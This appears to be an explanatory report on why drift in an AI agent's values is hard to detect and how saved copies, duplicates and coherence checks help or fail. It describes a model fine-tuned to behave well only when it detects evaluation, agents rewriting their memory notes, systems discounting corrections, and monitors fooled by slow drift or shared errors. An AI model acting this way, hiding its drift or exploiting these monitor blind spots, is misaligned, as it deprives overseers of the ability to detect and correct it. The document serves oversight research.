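Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good behaviour on a finite set of tests identifies only a class of policies that behave well on those tests, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. The class includes policies that respond to signs of being tested. To show that such policies can arise, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small Llama model comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and behave differently when the same purpose was only implied. Adding more tests with explicit signs of evaluation would not distinguish this model from one that always complies.

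How much this drift matters depends on how often the situation arises and what is at stake when it does. A tendency that appears only in conversations about fishing may do little harm in a system used by a bank. But if the tendency appears only when the system controls a large payment, a clean record of small payments is weak evidence that the system will handle large ones properly.

### Rewritten memories

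Drift can also alter the evidence of what the system valued before. Suppose an agent once aimed to minimise cost and now aims to minimise delivery time. If it also rewrites its notes to describe speed as its original goal, its record may match that of an agent that always had that goal, leaving no trace of the change.

Direct evidence on this case is scarce. The closest study is *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), which examines agents whose memories of past actions and results guide their later decisions. When breaking a rule repeatedly brings a higher reward, the agent's memory fills with successful violations and its policy shifts towards breaking the rule. This memory contributes to the drift but also records it, so a reader can follow the change from one round to the next.

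An agent could lose the record of its original goal without intending to hide it, because agents often summarise old notes to save space. An agent that now cares mainly about speed might keep the notes about late deliveries and drop the ones about cost. After enough rounds of summarising, nothing about the original goal might remain. Editing a file may still leave timestamps or inconsistencies elsewhere, so the evidence disappears completely only if the change reaches everything the agent can read.

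A copy of the old notes that the agent can't edit would reveal the rewriting. However, the history isn't always necessary. An operator who knows the intended goal can compare it directly with the agent's current behaviour, just as an estimator can sometimes find a system's current state without finding its initial state. The lost history matters more for establishing when the change happened, which past decisions it affected, and whether anyone authorised it.

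### When behaviour is the only evidence

A monitor with access only to a system's choices has less information than one with access to the whole record. Inferring goals from choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers usually describe the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and assume that the system chooses actions to maximize its total reward.

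The central difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero for everything is one of them, because every choice is then equally good. The problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

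Consider a purchasing agent that has to buy from supplier A or supplier B. It values A at 3 and B at 2, so it buys from A. Its value for B then drifts to −5, but it still buys from A every time, so its purchase log shows no trace of the drift. Later, supplier A closes and the operator gives the agent the option of buying nothing, which it values at 0. The agent now buys nothing, whereas before the drift it would have bought from B, since 2 is more than 0.

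Real systems don't always choose the best option. In a common model of this noise, the odds of choosing A over B equal e raised to the difference between their values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy comparisons of this kind can reveal more than perfect ones, because their frequencies show how far apart two options are in value as well as which is better. The table applies this model to several changes in the agent's values.

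| Change | Values of A, B and nothing | Noisy choices of A over B | Best choice between B and nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0 | 73% | B |
| B falls by 7 | 3, −5, 0 | 99.97% | Nothing |
| A and B fall by 7 | −4, −5, 0 | 73% | Nothing |
| All values double | 6, 4, 0 | 88% | B |
| All values fall by 7 | −4, −5, −7 | 73% | B |

If only B's value falls, a noisy agent almost stops choosing B by mistake, and a monitor that counts purchases would detect the change. If the values of A and B fall by the same amount, an agent choosing between them still picks each as often as before. No number of these purchases would reveal the drift, although the agent would now prefer to buy from neither. Doubling every value changes how often a noisy agent makes mistakes, but not which option is best. Lowering every value by the same amount, including the value of doing nothing, changes no choice in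 the table.

### Which differences are always harmless?

In tasks with several steps, even lowering every reward equally can change behavior. Taking 7 points off the reward for each step gives a system a reason to finish early if it can. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) identified a change, now called potential shaping, that does not alter which policy is best. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

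Along any complete path, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. The total reward of every path from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best path stays the best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot gets an extra 90 points for entering a depot, then loses 100 points when it leaves one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss counts as 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, so visiting the depot brings no net gain.

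Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes that preserve every preference between gambles over complete histories. Drift of these two kinds is harmless in any environment, provided that the discount factor stays the same. Suppose drift gives a robot a bonus of 90 points for visiting a depot and a loss of 100 points one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, the loss is worth only 80 points, so each visit brings a net gain of 10. With a bonus of 90,000 and a loss of 100,000, the gain would be 10,000, which could outweigh all the robot's other rewards. The robot's behaviour would not have revealed either version of the drift before the discount factor changed.

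Other differences stay hidden only as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land in the square to the right, the one above that or the one below that. Its other moves slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 point for landing in any of the three squares on the right. Another takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right but gives 2 points for landing in either diagonal square. Both give an average of 1 point for trying to move right, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. If the rewards on the left are the same with their signs reversed, the two functions also give the same average for every other move.

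A robot could therefore drift from the first reward function to the second without moving any differently while the floor is wet. Once the floor dries and every move goes exactly where the robot aims, it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

This can happen even if the environment changes only slightly. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any observed behaviour, some reward functions that explain it equally well will disagree as much as possible in the new environment. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that small changes usually have this effect. If the environment barely changes, the reward functions that disagree must contain large amounts that almost cancel, as in the depot example. Skalse and Abate also describe conditions under which an observer who favours simple reward functions will probably come close to the right one. The strongest version of the result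 assumes that rewards depend on where a move ends up, and Skalse and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to simpler kinds of reward.

The first visible sign of drift in the purchasing agent or the robot could be the harmful action itself. Observing them in more environments beforehand would help, because a dry floor may reveal a difference that doesn't show on a slippery one.

### Values and decision-making that change together

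All of this assumes that the system is good at achieving its goals, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The paper is about learning human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward.

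In a less artificial example, a system that prefers A to B and chooses the best option behaves exactly like one that prefers B to A and chooses the worst option. Observing them in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed values and the reversed planner cancel in all of them. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because describing the second system takes little more than adding two minus signs to the description of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores the reward, are even simpler than the realistic ones.

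If a system's values and planner both reversed, its behaviour would stay the same in every situation. It would do no new harm, and someone who defines goals by behaviour would deny that it had drifted. But if a developer then repaired the planner, or copied the values into a new system that chose well, the resulting system would competently pursue the opposite of the old one's apparent goals. To rule this out, the developer would need to know something about how the old system made its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer can't learn this from observing behaviour without further assumptions.

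## Why is drift in beliefs easier to notice than drift in values?

Suppose a purchasing agent comes to believe that a supplier delivers on time 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Over the next 60 orders it expects 3 late deliveries and gets about 12, which is too many to explain by chance. Its record contains both the forecasts and the delivery dates, so the agent can discover the mistake by itself. Now suppose it comes to care more about speed than cost. It buys from faster suppliers, and all its forecasts about price and delivery come true. The agent may see from its record that its purchases have changed, but it can't learn from the deliveries that it was wrong to want speed.

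Elizabeth Anscombe described the underlying difference in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. A belief is like the detective's list, and looking in the basket can prove it wrong. A goal is like the shopper's list, and to find out whether that list is wrong, someone has to ask the person he is shopping for.

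In the two-number model of self-monitoring, an operator had to supply the outside reading of v. For many beliefs, ordinary events provide such readings without extra effort. This works only while the system keeps using the belief to make predictions and sees how they turn out. If the system wrongly decides that a supplier is always late and stops buying from it, it will get no deliveries that could correct the mistake.

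### When the inputs look the same

A belief can become false without any sign of it in the data the system receives. Machine learning researchers study this as concept drift, a change over time in the data a model works on. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes changes in the inputs, X, from changes in the rule that connects inputs to correct labels, p(y|X), and calls the second kind real drift.

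Gama and colleagues give the example of software that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for a home. At first, articles about houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. When the user buys a house and starts looking for a holiday home, the correct labels swap, but the same kinds of articles keep arriving each morning. The user has in effect revised the goal without telling the software, so its belief about what the user wants is out of date. Gama and colleagues note that methods for handling real drift typically rely on feedback about the model's predictions, such as which articles the user went on to read.

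Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound on how accurate a detector can be without such feedback. If the detector sees a batch of inputs and must decide which of two equally likely rules applies, the old or the new, its accuracy is at most (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance between the inputs under the two rules (the largest difference in the probability of any event). If δ is 0.1, no detector can be right more than 55% of the time. If δ is zero, the limit is chance, 50%, however large the batch.

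The proof combines two standard facts: the best possible accuracy depends only on how far apart the two distributions are, and no calculation on the inputs can move them further apart. Sanderink acknowledges that the basic limit was already known. This proof complements the one by Li and colleagues, which concerns runs with identical records, by also covering inputs that differ slightly.

Sanderink tested the bound on image classification, using a score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. A detector that averaged the model's estimates of its own error over 10,000 images scored 0.955 when the images themselves had changed. When only the correct labels had changed, it scored exactly 0.500. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) similarly reports exactly zero change in every measure it tracked when only the rule changed. These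 results illustrate the limit but add little evidence for it, because a calculation on unchanged inputs had to give an unchanged answer.

A test on a model that ranks up to 100 American shares is more informative, because nobody arranged its drift. In 2021 the model's 90-day rankings had a correlation of about −0.07 with the actual results, though market volatility had given no warning. A detector built from the model's estimates of its own error scored about 0.55 at picking out bad trading days. A detector built mainly from the results of earlier rankings scored 0.72, but it had to wait 20 trading days for each result. In the simulation over the full period, the version of the strategy that stopped trading in response to these warnings had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for the version that ignored them.

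Detectors that use only inputs are still useful, because labels are often expensive or late and because the inputs and the rule linking them to labels can change together. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested seven of these detectors on 11 real data streams in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* and recommended three, depending on what the user wants to optimise. All seven can detect a change in the rule only if the inputs also shift.

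Labels only partly solve the problem. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that no detector of real drift works for every possible stream of data, even with labels and as much data as it needs. They also showed that a model's error rate, which many detectors track, is an unreliable sign of drift. Suppose the news software wrongly discards articles about gardens, which are 10% of the total. The user then loses interest in gardens and becomes interested in mortgages, another 10% that the software discards. The error rate stays at 10%. If the site had simply published more about gardens, the error rate would have risen without any change in the user's interests. A monitor could distinguish these cases by keeping the labels for each topic instead of only the error rate.

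### Contrary evidence treated as noise

A system can also have evidence against a belief and fail to use it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that this is a particular danger for systems that modify themselves, because they can change how strongly they respond to errors. If corrections tend to lower such a system's reward, it has an incentive to give them less weight. It would keep learning its main task and might still look competent, while corrections changed it less and less.

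In a Kalman filter, changing one parameter can leave a direct reading of v with almost no effect on the estimate. The filter gives the reading a weight of P/(P + R), where P is the variance of its current estimate and R is the noise variance it assumes for the reading. With P at 0.50 and R at 0.01, as in the two-number example, the weight is 98%. If the system revised R to 100, the weight would fall to 0.5%, and the estimate would hardly move even if the reading were accurate.

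Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small artificial classification task, comparing a model that stopped training at a fixed budget with one that continued. The two models had almost identical accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both received the same corrections, the model that had trained longer improved 11.8% less on new examples. Its accuracy rose by 0.0044, compared with 0.0050 for the other model, but the reported spread around each figure was more than 0.003. Neither model modified itself, either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism, though Wang and colleagues also cite research in which neural networks gradually lost the ability to learn from new data.

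This failure is a practical limit, since the errors are still in the record and another monitor could find them. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the system directly by giving it a fixed set of corrections at intervals and measuring how much it changes in response. A shrinking response would be a warning even if the system's ordinary performance stayed the same.

### A goal held as a belief

Goals can share some of the advantage that beliefs have. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person and a robot that share one reward function, which only the person knows. The robot's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it is, and it has to estimate the function from what the person does. Its more specific aims are therefore beliefs that the person's actions can contradict.

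Suppose a purchasing agent thinks its operator is equally likely to care more about cost or more about speed. It orders express delivery, and the operator cancels the order. If an operator who cares more about cost would cancel 80% of the time, and one who cares more about speed 10% of the time, the probability that the operator cares more about cost rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The agent can use the cancellation to correct its belief about the goal, whereas an agent with a fixed preference for speed would have treated it as an obstacle.

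This works only if the agent has a reasonably accurate model of how the operator's wishes lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the agent can't derive such a model from behaviour alone. The agent must also start by giving the operator's real goal a nonzero probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The original model assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed, so an agent built on it would need an extension to follow an authorised revision.

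The deeper difficulty is that wanting what the operator wants is itself a value. If the agent stopped caring about the operator's wishes, it could still predict them perfectly, but it would no longer treat a cancelled order as a mistake. Wang and colleagues propose making uncertainty about human goals a part of the system that it can't modify. This would protect the error signal, provided the rest of the system kept acting on it.

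### Why drift can look like improvement

A system whose values have changed may examine the change carefully and honestly conclude that it was for the better. Suppose a purchasing agent scores each offer from 0 to 10 for low price and for speed, and its weights drift from 80% price and 20% speed to 30% price and 70% speed.

| Offer | Cheapness | Speed | Score before drift | Score after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
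| Slow supplier | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Fast supplier | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The agent used to buy from the slow supplier and now buys from the fast one. If it reviews its history with its present weights, it finds that the score of its purchases has risen from 4.8 to 6.8. Under the original weights, the score has fallen from 7.8 to 4.8. The agent is honest and its arithmetic is correct. It would report the same kind of improvement if its operator had authorised the new weights, so its approval of the change is not evidence either way about whether the change was drift.

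People who change their minds about a moral question usually think their new view is better, and sometimes they are right. They may be able to give reasons, such as a fact they hadn't known or a contradiction in their old view. These reasons deserve attention, but a system that judges such reasons with its new values will probably find them more convincing than it would have before.

### Trusting a later self

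One response is for the system to decide in advance how far to trust its later judgment. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict rule in *Belief and the Will* (1984), which he called the reflection principle:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

If you suppose that you will later give a claim A the probability r, then under that supposition you should give it the probability r now. For example, supposing that tomorrow's weather forecast will make you 70% confident of rain on Sunday, you should already be 70% confident.

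Van Fraassen's original argument was that anyone who breaks the rule can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Take someone who is going to a party and thinks there is an even chance of getting drunk enough to be 90% confident of driving home safely. While sober, this person puts the real chance of getting home safely in that condition at only 50%. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

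- Before the party, the bookmaker pays the driver £5 for a promise of £10 if the drive is safe. The deal is off unless the driver becomes 90% confident.
- The bookmaker also gets the driver to bet £2, at even odds, on becoming that confident.
- If the driver does become that confident, the bookmaker sells the same promise back for £9.

If the driver becomes confident, the two promises cancel out, leaving the driver with a £4 loss on them and a £2 win on the side bet. Otherwise the driver just loses the £2. Either way the driver loses £2, despite having considered every bet fair when making it.

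The sober driver's caution still seems right. Maher uses drinking and driving to argue that people should discount in advance the opinions they will form while drunk. David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) gives a purer example, an imaginary drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it shouldn't conclude that they can probably fly because they will soon be sure of it, since the drug would produce that confidence whether or not it was true.

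*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) also challenges the betting argument itself. It proves that, without doubtful assumptions of infallibility, someone who breaks the reflection principle but updates correctly on evidence does not face a certain loss. Van Fraassen (1995) defended the principle with an argument that doesn't use bets. He discussed the case of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would change what he believed and wanted. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so he didn't need to recognise the change while it lasted.

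A system that expects to drift therefore has good reason not to defer to its later self. But after the drift, only the later self can check for it. Someone who has taken Christensen's drug and believes they can fly may be perfectly coherent, but can learn the truth by trying. If the drug instead removed all concern for other people, no experiment would contradict the new attitude.

### What coherence tests can find

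Checks for internal consistency can still find some kinds of drift. If only some of the purchasing agent's decisions have changed, it might prefer supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed ranking allows. It might also use its old weights for large orders and its new ones for small orders, and be unable to explain the difference. These checks are most useful during a change, because once the new weights apply everywhere, the agent is as consistent as it was at the start.

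Beliefs can also be tested against a rule of reasoning. A system that updates correctly on evidence can't expect its confidence to move in a particular direction, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident today. Suppose it gives 100 unrelated claims a probability of 40% each, and a month later their average is 60%. If its original estimates were sound, the average should rarely have moved by more than about 10 points. Either those estimates were poor or something other than evidence pushed them up. The system can do this calculation from its own record, though the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Values have no equivalent test, because no standard rule of reasoning determines how much weight an agent should expect to give to speed, for example, next month.

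### How people misjudge their own changes

A person who wants to know whether their values have changed will usually try to remember what they used to think. Wittgenstein questions this kind of check in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to remember the page of the timetable. This helps only if the remembered page is correct, and consulting memory again doesn't establish that. Wittgenstein compares such a check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true.

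Goethals and Reckman tested people's memory of their own attitudes in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They asked high-school students for their views on 30 social issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. Some days later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, used prepared arguments to defend the opposite side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had favoured it turned against it.

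Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old views as close to their new ones. On average, the students who had originally favoured busing recalled opposing it. The study covered one topic and one conversation, but it shows that when an attitude changes, the memory people would use to detect the change can shift too, even when they are trying to be accurate.

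The scale that people use to judge themselves can also move. Suppose an employee rates the openness of the office at 5 out of 7 both before and after a programme meant to improve how the organisation works. Perhaps nothing changed, but the office may have become more open while the employee's standards rose by the same amount, or the employee may now mean something different by openness. *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, 1976) calls the shift in standards beta change and the shift in meaning gamma change, while alpha change is a real difference measured on a constant scale. To look for gamma change, the paper proposes comparing which answers go together before and after, because a concept whose meaning has changed should relate differently to the others. This method can work from the questionnaires alone, but it doesn't reveal a scale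 that has shifted evenly, a problem that can also affect people who rate AI systems.

Howard and colleagues (1979) proposed a remedy in *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations*, which covers five studies of training and similar programmes. In one, a workshop meant to make people less dogmatic appeared to have made them more so. Interviews suggested that participants had only learned during the workshop how dogmatic they had been beforehand. Howard and colleagues therefore asked participants at the end to rate themselves twice, as they were now and as they had been at the start. This retrospective pre-test applies the same standard to both ratings. The changes it showed agreed better with outside measures, such as judges' ratings, than the changes shown by the usual before-and-after comparison.

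The obvious criticism of the retrospective pre-test is that it relies on memory. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) followed students taking a study skills course. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. A retrospective pre-test would therefore have shown progress, even though the course hadn't improved their grades.

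The students in the busing experiment underestimated how much they had changed, and those on the study course overestimated it. Conway and Ross attribute these errors to people reconstructing the past from their present state and their expectations about change. People expect a course to improve them, but they don't usually expect one conversation to reverse their opinions. The researchers could measure the error in both experiments because they had kept the original questionnaires, which the students could not consult or change.

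## Do saved copies, duplicates and extra self-tests help?

A system can keep its own equivalent of those questionnaires by saving a copy of its internal standard somewhere it can't alter. Add this copy, c, to the two-number model, in which v is the value the system acts on and r is the standard it stores. The system can now measure v − c as well as v − r. With columns for v, r and c, the measurement matrix has rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Its rank is 2 and there are three hidden numbers, so one direction is still unobservable, (1, 1, 1), in which all three numbers shift equally. But c can't change after the save, so no such shift can happen, and any later change in v appears in v − c.

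If the system reads v − c at every step with a noise variance of 0.01, the variance of v settles at about 0.006 and is no larger after 1,000 steps than after 100. When the system measured only the gap v − r, the variance reached 0.50 after 100 steps and kept growing.

This calculation assumes that c is exactly the intended goal. Suppose instead that the person who wrote the standard typically misses the goal by 0.2 (a variance of 0.04), and that the system starts by following what that person wrote. The variance of v around the intended goal then settles at about 0.046. Further comparisons don't reduce it, because comparing v with the copy can detect only drift since the save, not a mistake that was already there.

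Stored copies seem to keep agents following their plans. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, an agent that lost only the store holding its commitments abandoned its own plan at almost every step, though it still matched its actions to the right targets. The agents achieved nothing at their actual task, so the result concerns consistency rather than usefulness.

### Protecting the copy and the comparison

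The system must not be able to change the saved copy or the procedure that compares it with current behaviour. Protecting the copy is mostly a solved problem. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. *DreamLedger* (2026) used hashes in a log that checks an agent's predictions against later sensor readings. In simulation, all 165 independent replays of the log succeeded, and mismatched hashes exposed tampering. But a hash can't reveal that the sensor has started giving wrong readings, and *DreamLedger* notes that diagnosing this requires an independent reference.

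The need to protect the comparison procedure is easier to overlook. A protected copy is of little use if the system can decide how large a difference counts as drift. Many monitors are designed to adjust their own alarm thresholds to keep the rate of false alarms steady. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculated the disadvantage of raising the threshold a little after each alarm and lowering it a little after each quiet step. A number called the gain sets the size of these adjustments.

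Suppose the monitor is set to raise an alarm on 1% of steps, with a gain of 0.1. If the score jumps by 2 and stays there, the monitor raises about 2 / 0.1 = 20 extra alarms in total, then returns to 1%, however long the change lasts. If the score instead rises by 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate increases only to 1.1% and is still 1.1% after 100,000 steps, when the score has risen by 10. A record of the threshold would show that it had also risen by about 10, but the alarms alone give almost no warning.

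Atarmla also proved a limit on every monitor that must tolerate some harmless drift. Suppose a monitor must ignore drift of up to 1 unit a day in either direction. If harmless drift lowers the score by 1 unit a day while a fault raises it by 2, the score rises by 1 unit a day, which the monitor must also ignore. A fault can therefore go undetected if it shifts the score at up to twice the tolerated rate, and given enough time it can grow to any size.

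With a saved copy, the operator can use a better rule, which limits the total distance from the copy instead of the speed of change. By the same argument, a fault could then go undetected only up to twice the permitted distance.

### What the copy leaves open

When the principal authorises a new goal, the saved copy becomes out of date, and comparing the system with it falsely indicates drift until someone replaces the copy. If the system can do this itself, it can also save a standard that has drifted, so the principal has to approve each replacement.

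A saved text doesn't preserve the way the system used to read it. Saving the whole model and having the old and new versions judge the same cases would reveal a change in interpretation. But the old version may judge badly in situations it didn't encounter in training, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the new version has drifted.

Even a perfect copy of the model can't reveal a change in what its words refer to. In the alias example from Li and colleagues, a saved copy of the agent would update the same wrong service.

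### Comparing three clocks

An operator can also run several copies of a system and compare them. If two copies disagree, at least one has changed, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three copies, the three-cornered hat method can estimate how unsteady each one is. Clockmakers use this method when they have no perfect clock for comparison.

If the clocks' errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their individual variances. Suppose these variances are 5 for clocks A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. Adding the two figures that involve A and subtracting the other gives twice A's variance, because B and C cancel:

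A = (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1

B = (5 + 13 − 10) / 2 = 4

C = (10 + 13 − 5) / 2 = 9

Clock A is the steadiest. If all three clocks start to gain an extra minute a day, the differences between them don't change. The calculation therefore gives the same three variances and still ranks A as the steadiest, even though A is gaining that extra minute too.

*Explicit Ensemble Mean Clock Synchronization for Optimal Atomic Time Scale Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in groups of atomic clocks. The clocks provide only relative readings, so an error shared by all of them is unobservable, and a Kalman filter's error in estimating it grows without limit. The filter can still synchronize the clocks with one another, so they may agree closely while drifting further from the correct time.

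If only some of the clocks share errors, the calculation can pick the wrong clock. The table shows what happens if the errors of B and C have a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the variance of their difference from 13 to 7.

| Clock | True variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the same drift added to all | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
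| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

B now looks like the best clock because B and C share some errors. If the correlation were five sixths, the formula would give B a variance of −1. A variance can't be negative, so the clockmaker would at least have a sign that something was wrong, though too little data can also produce a negative figure.

Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, used the method on three inexpensive clocks that take their time from navigation satellites, with antennas on the same roof in Toronto. In some runs, they made two of the clocks use largely different satellites. When they lifted this restriction in one mode, the instability of the difference between those clocks over 1,000 seconds fell by 63%.

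The clocks may have become more accurate, because each could now use more satellites. But they also had more satellites in common, so more of their errors would have cancelled in the comparison. The 63% doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Lau and colleagues write that errors common to all three clocks require a comparison with a traceable reference, one whose accuracy has been independently established.

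### The kilogram and its copies

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept it near Paris with six official copies. According to the US standards institute NIST, most of the copies gained mass relative to the prototype, by an average of around 50 micrograms over 100 years. Weighing the cylinders against one another couldn't show whether the copies had gained mass, the prototype had lost it, or both.

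In Scientific American's *The Race to Replace the Kilogram*, Michael Stock of the BIPM suggested that the prototype kilogram was probably losing mass, since it seemed unlikely that all the copies would gain mass while the prototype stayed the same. This is a reasonable guess if the copies change independently, but they were made of the same alloy and stored in the same vault, so a common cause could have affected them all.

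A later episode shows more clearly that a group of duplicates can miss a drift they share. After 1992, BIPM locked the prototype away and maintained the kilogram with ten working standards, which it compared with one another, until it took the prototype out again in 2014. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that every working standard had lost mass relative to the prototype, by 18 to 88 micrograms. As a result, BIPM's kilogram was off by 35 micrograms, although BIPM had put its uncertainty at 7. BIPM had noticed the standards drifting apart, "but not the common drift". CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises BIPM, announced corrections to calibration certificates that BIPM had issued over the previous eleven years.

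The standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass, so wear was the likely cause. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) explains that since 2015 BIPM has divided its standards into groups with very different levels of use. If wear continues, the heavily used standards should lose mass faster than the others, and comparing the groups will reveal a loss that equal use could have hidden.

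Developers could likewise keep some copies of an AI agent away from the conversations or training that might cause drift. This works only for causes that someone has thought of, and only if the protected copies don't change for other reasons.

The 2019 definition fixes the kilogram through the Planck constant, a constant of nature that can't wear out. Laboratories can now measure mass without the prototype, but their results still differ too much for each to set its own kilogram. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram* (2025), they use a shared value based on measurements from several institutes. Since March 2026, the shared value has been 12 micrograms below the value based on the prototype, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Some institutes balance a weight against an electromagnetic force, and others measure spheres of pure silicon and add up the masses of the atoms.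 An error in one method is unlikely to appear in the other.

No constant of nature determines what an operator wants from a purchasing agent. The closest equivalent is the operator's own decision, which can change.

### Models that judge one another

When developers have a group of language models check one another's work, they learn about differences between the models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models can identify good reasoning better than a model trained to score each step. However, a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and no check for disagreement could have flagged those answers. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, each from a common convention or rule of thumb. The panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems.

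Suppose three judges each get 10% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all three will be wrong in about one case in 20. Adding more judges with the same blind spot won't bring the rate below one in 20.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Of the combinations it tested, a mix of leading models and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes. It also proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. Identifying those judges requires examples with known answers.

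Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. If several models accept both a claim and its opposite, they must all be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) develops a check that counts these shared contradictions, but shows that it fails when the shared error is consistent. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that using models to evaluate other models can add uncertainty unless someone checks the results against human judgment or the task itself.

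These studies measured mistakes in answers and judgments, not drift in values. Whether duplicates would reveal value drift depends on its cause. If a supplier's persuasive email changes one purchasing agent, its choices will start to differ from those of its copies, but if a training update changes every copy in the same way, they will continue to agree. If the email changes two of three copies, a majority vote will go against the one that hasn't drifted.

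### Drift that cancels in the readings

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly which disturbances a monitor can miss. They studied systems such as power grids and water networks, and treated any failure or attack as an unknown input, u. In simplified form, their equations are:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

The matrix B determines how the input pushes the state x, and D determines how it corrupts the readings y directly. Let y(x₁, u, t) be the readings at time t when the system starts in state x₁ and the input u acts on it. The input is undetectable if some starting states x₁ and x₂ satisfy this condition at all times:

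y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

The disturbed system then gives the same readings as an undisturbed one that started in a different state. Li and colleagues' proof also depends on two runs with the same record, but here the equations determine whether such a pair exists.

Because the system is linear, we can subtract one side from the other. This gives a starting state, x₁ − x₂, from which the input keeps every reading at zero while the state goes on changing. The readings stay at zero because the input's effect on them cancels the effect of the system's own motion. This hidden change in the state is called the zero dynamics.

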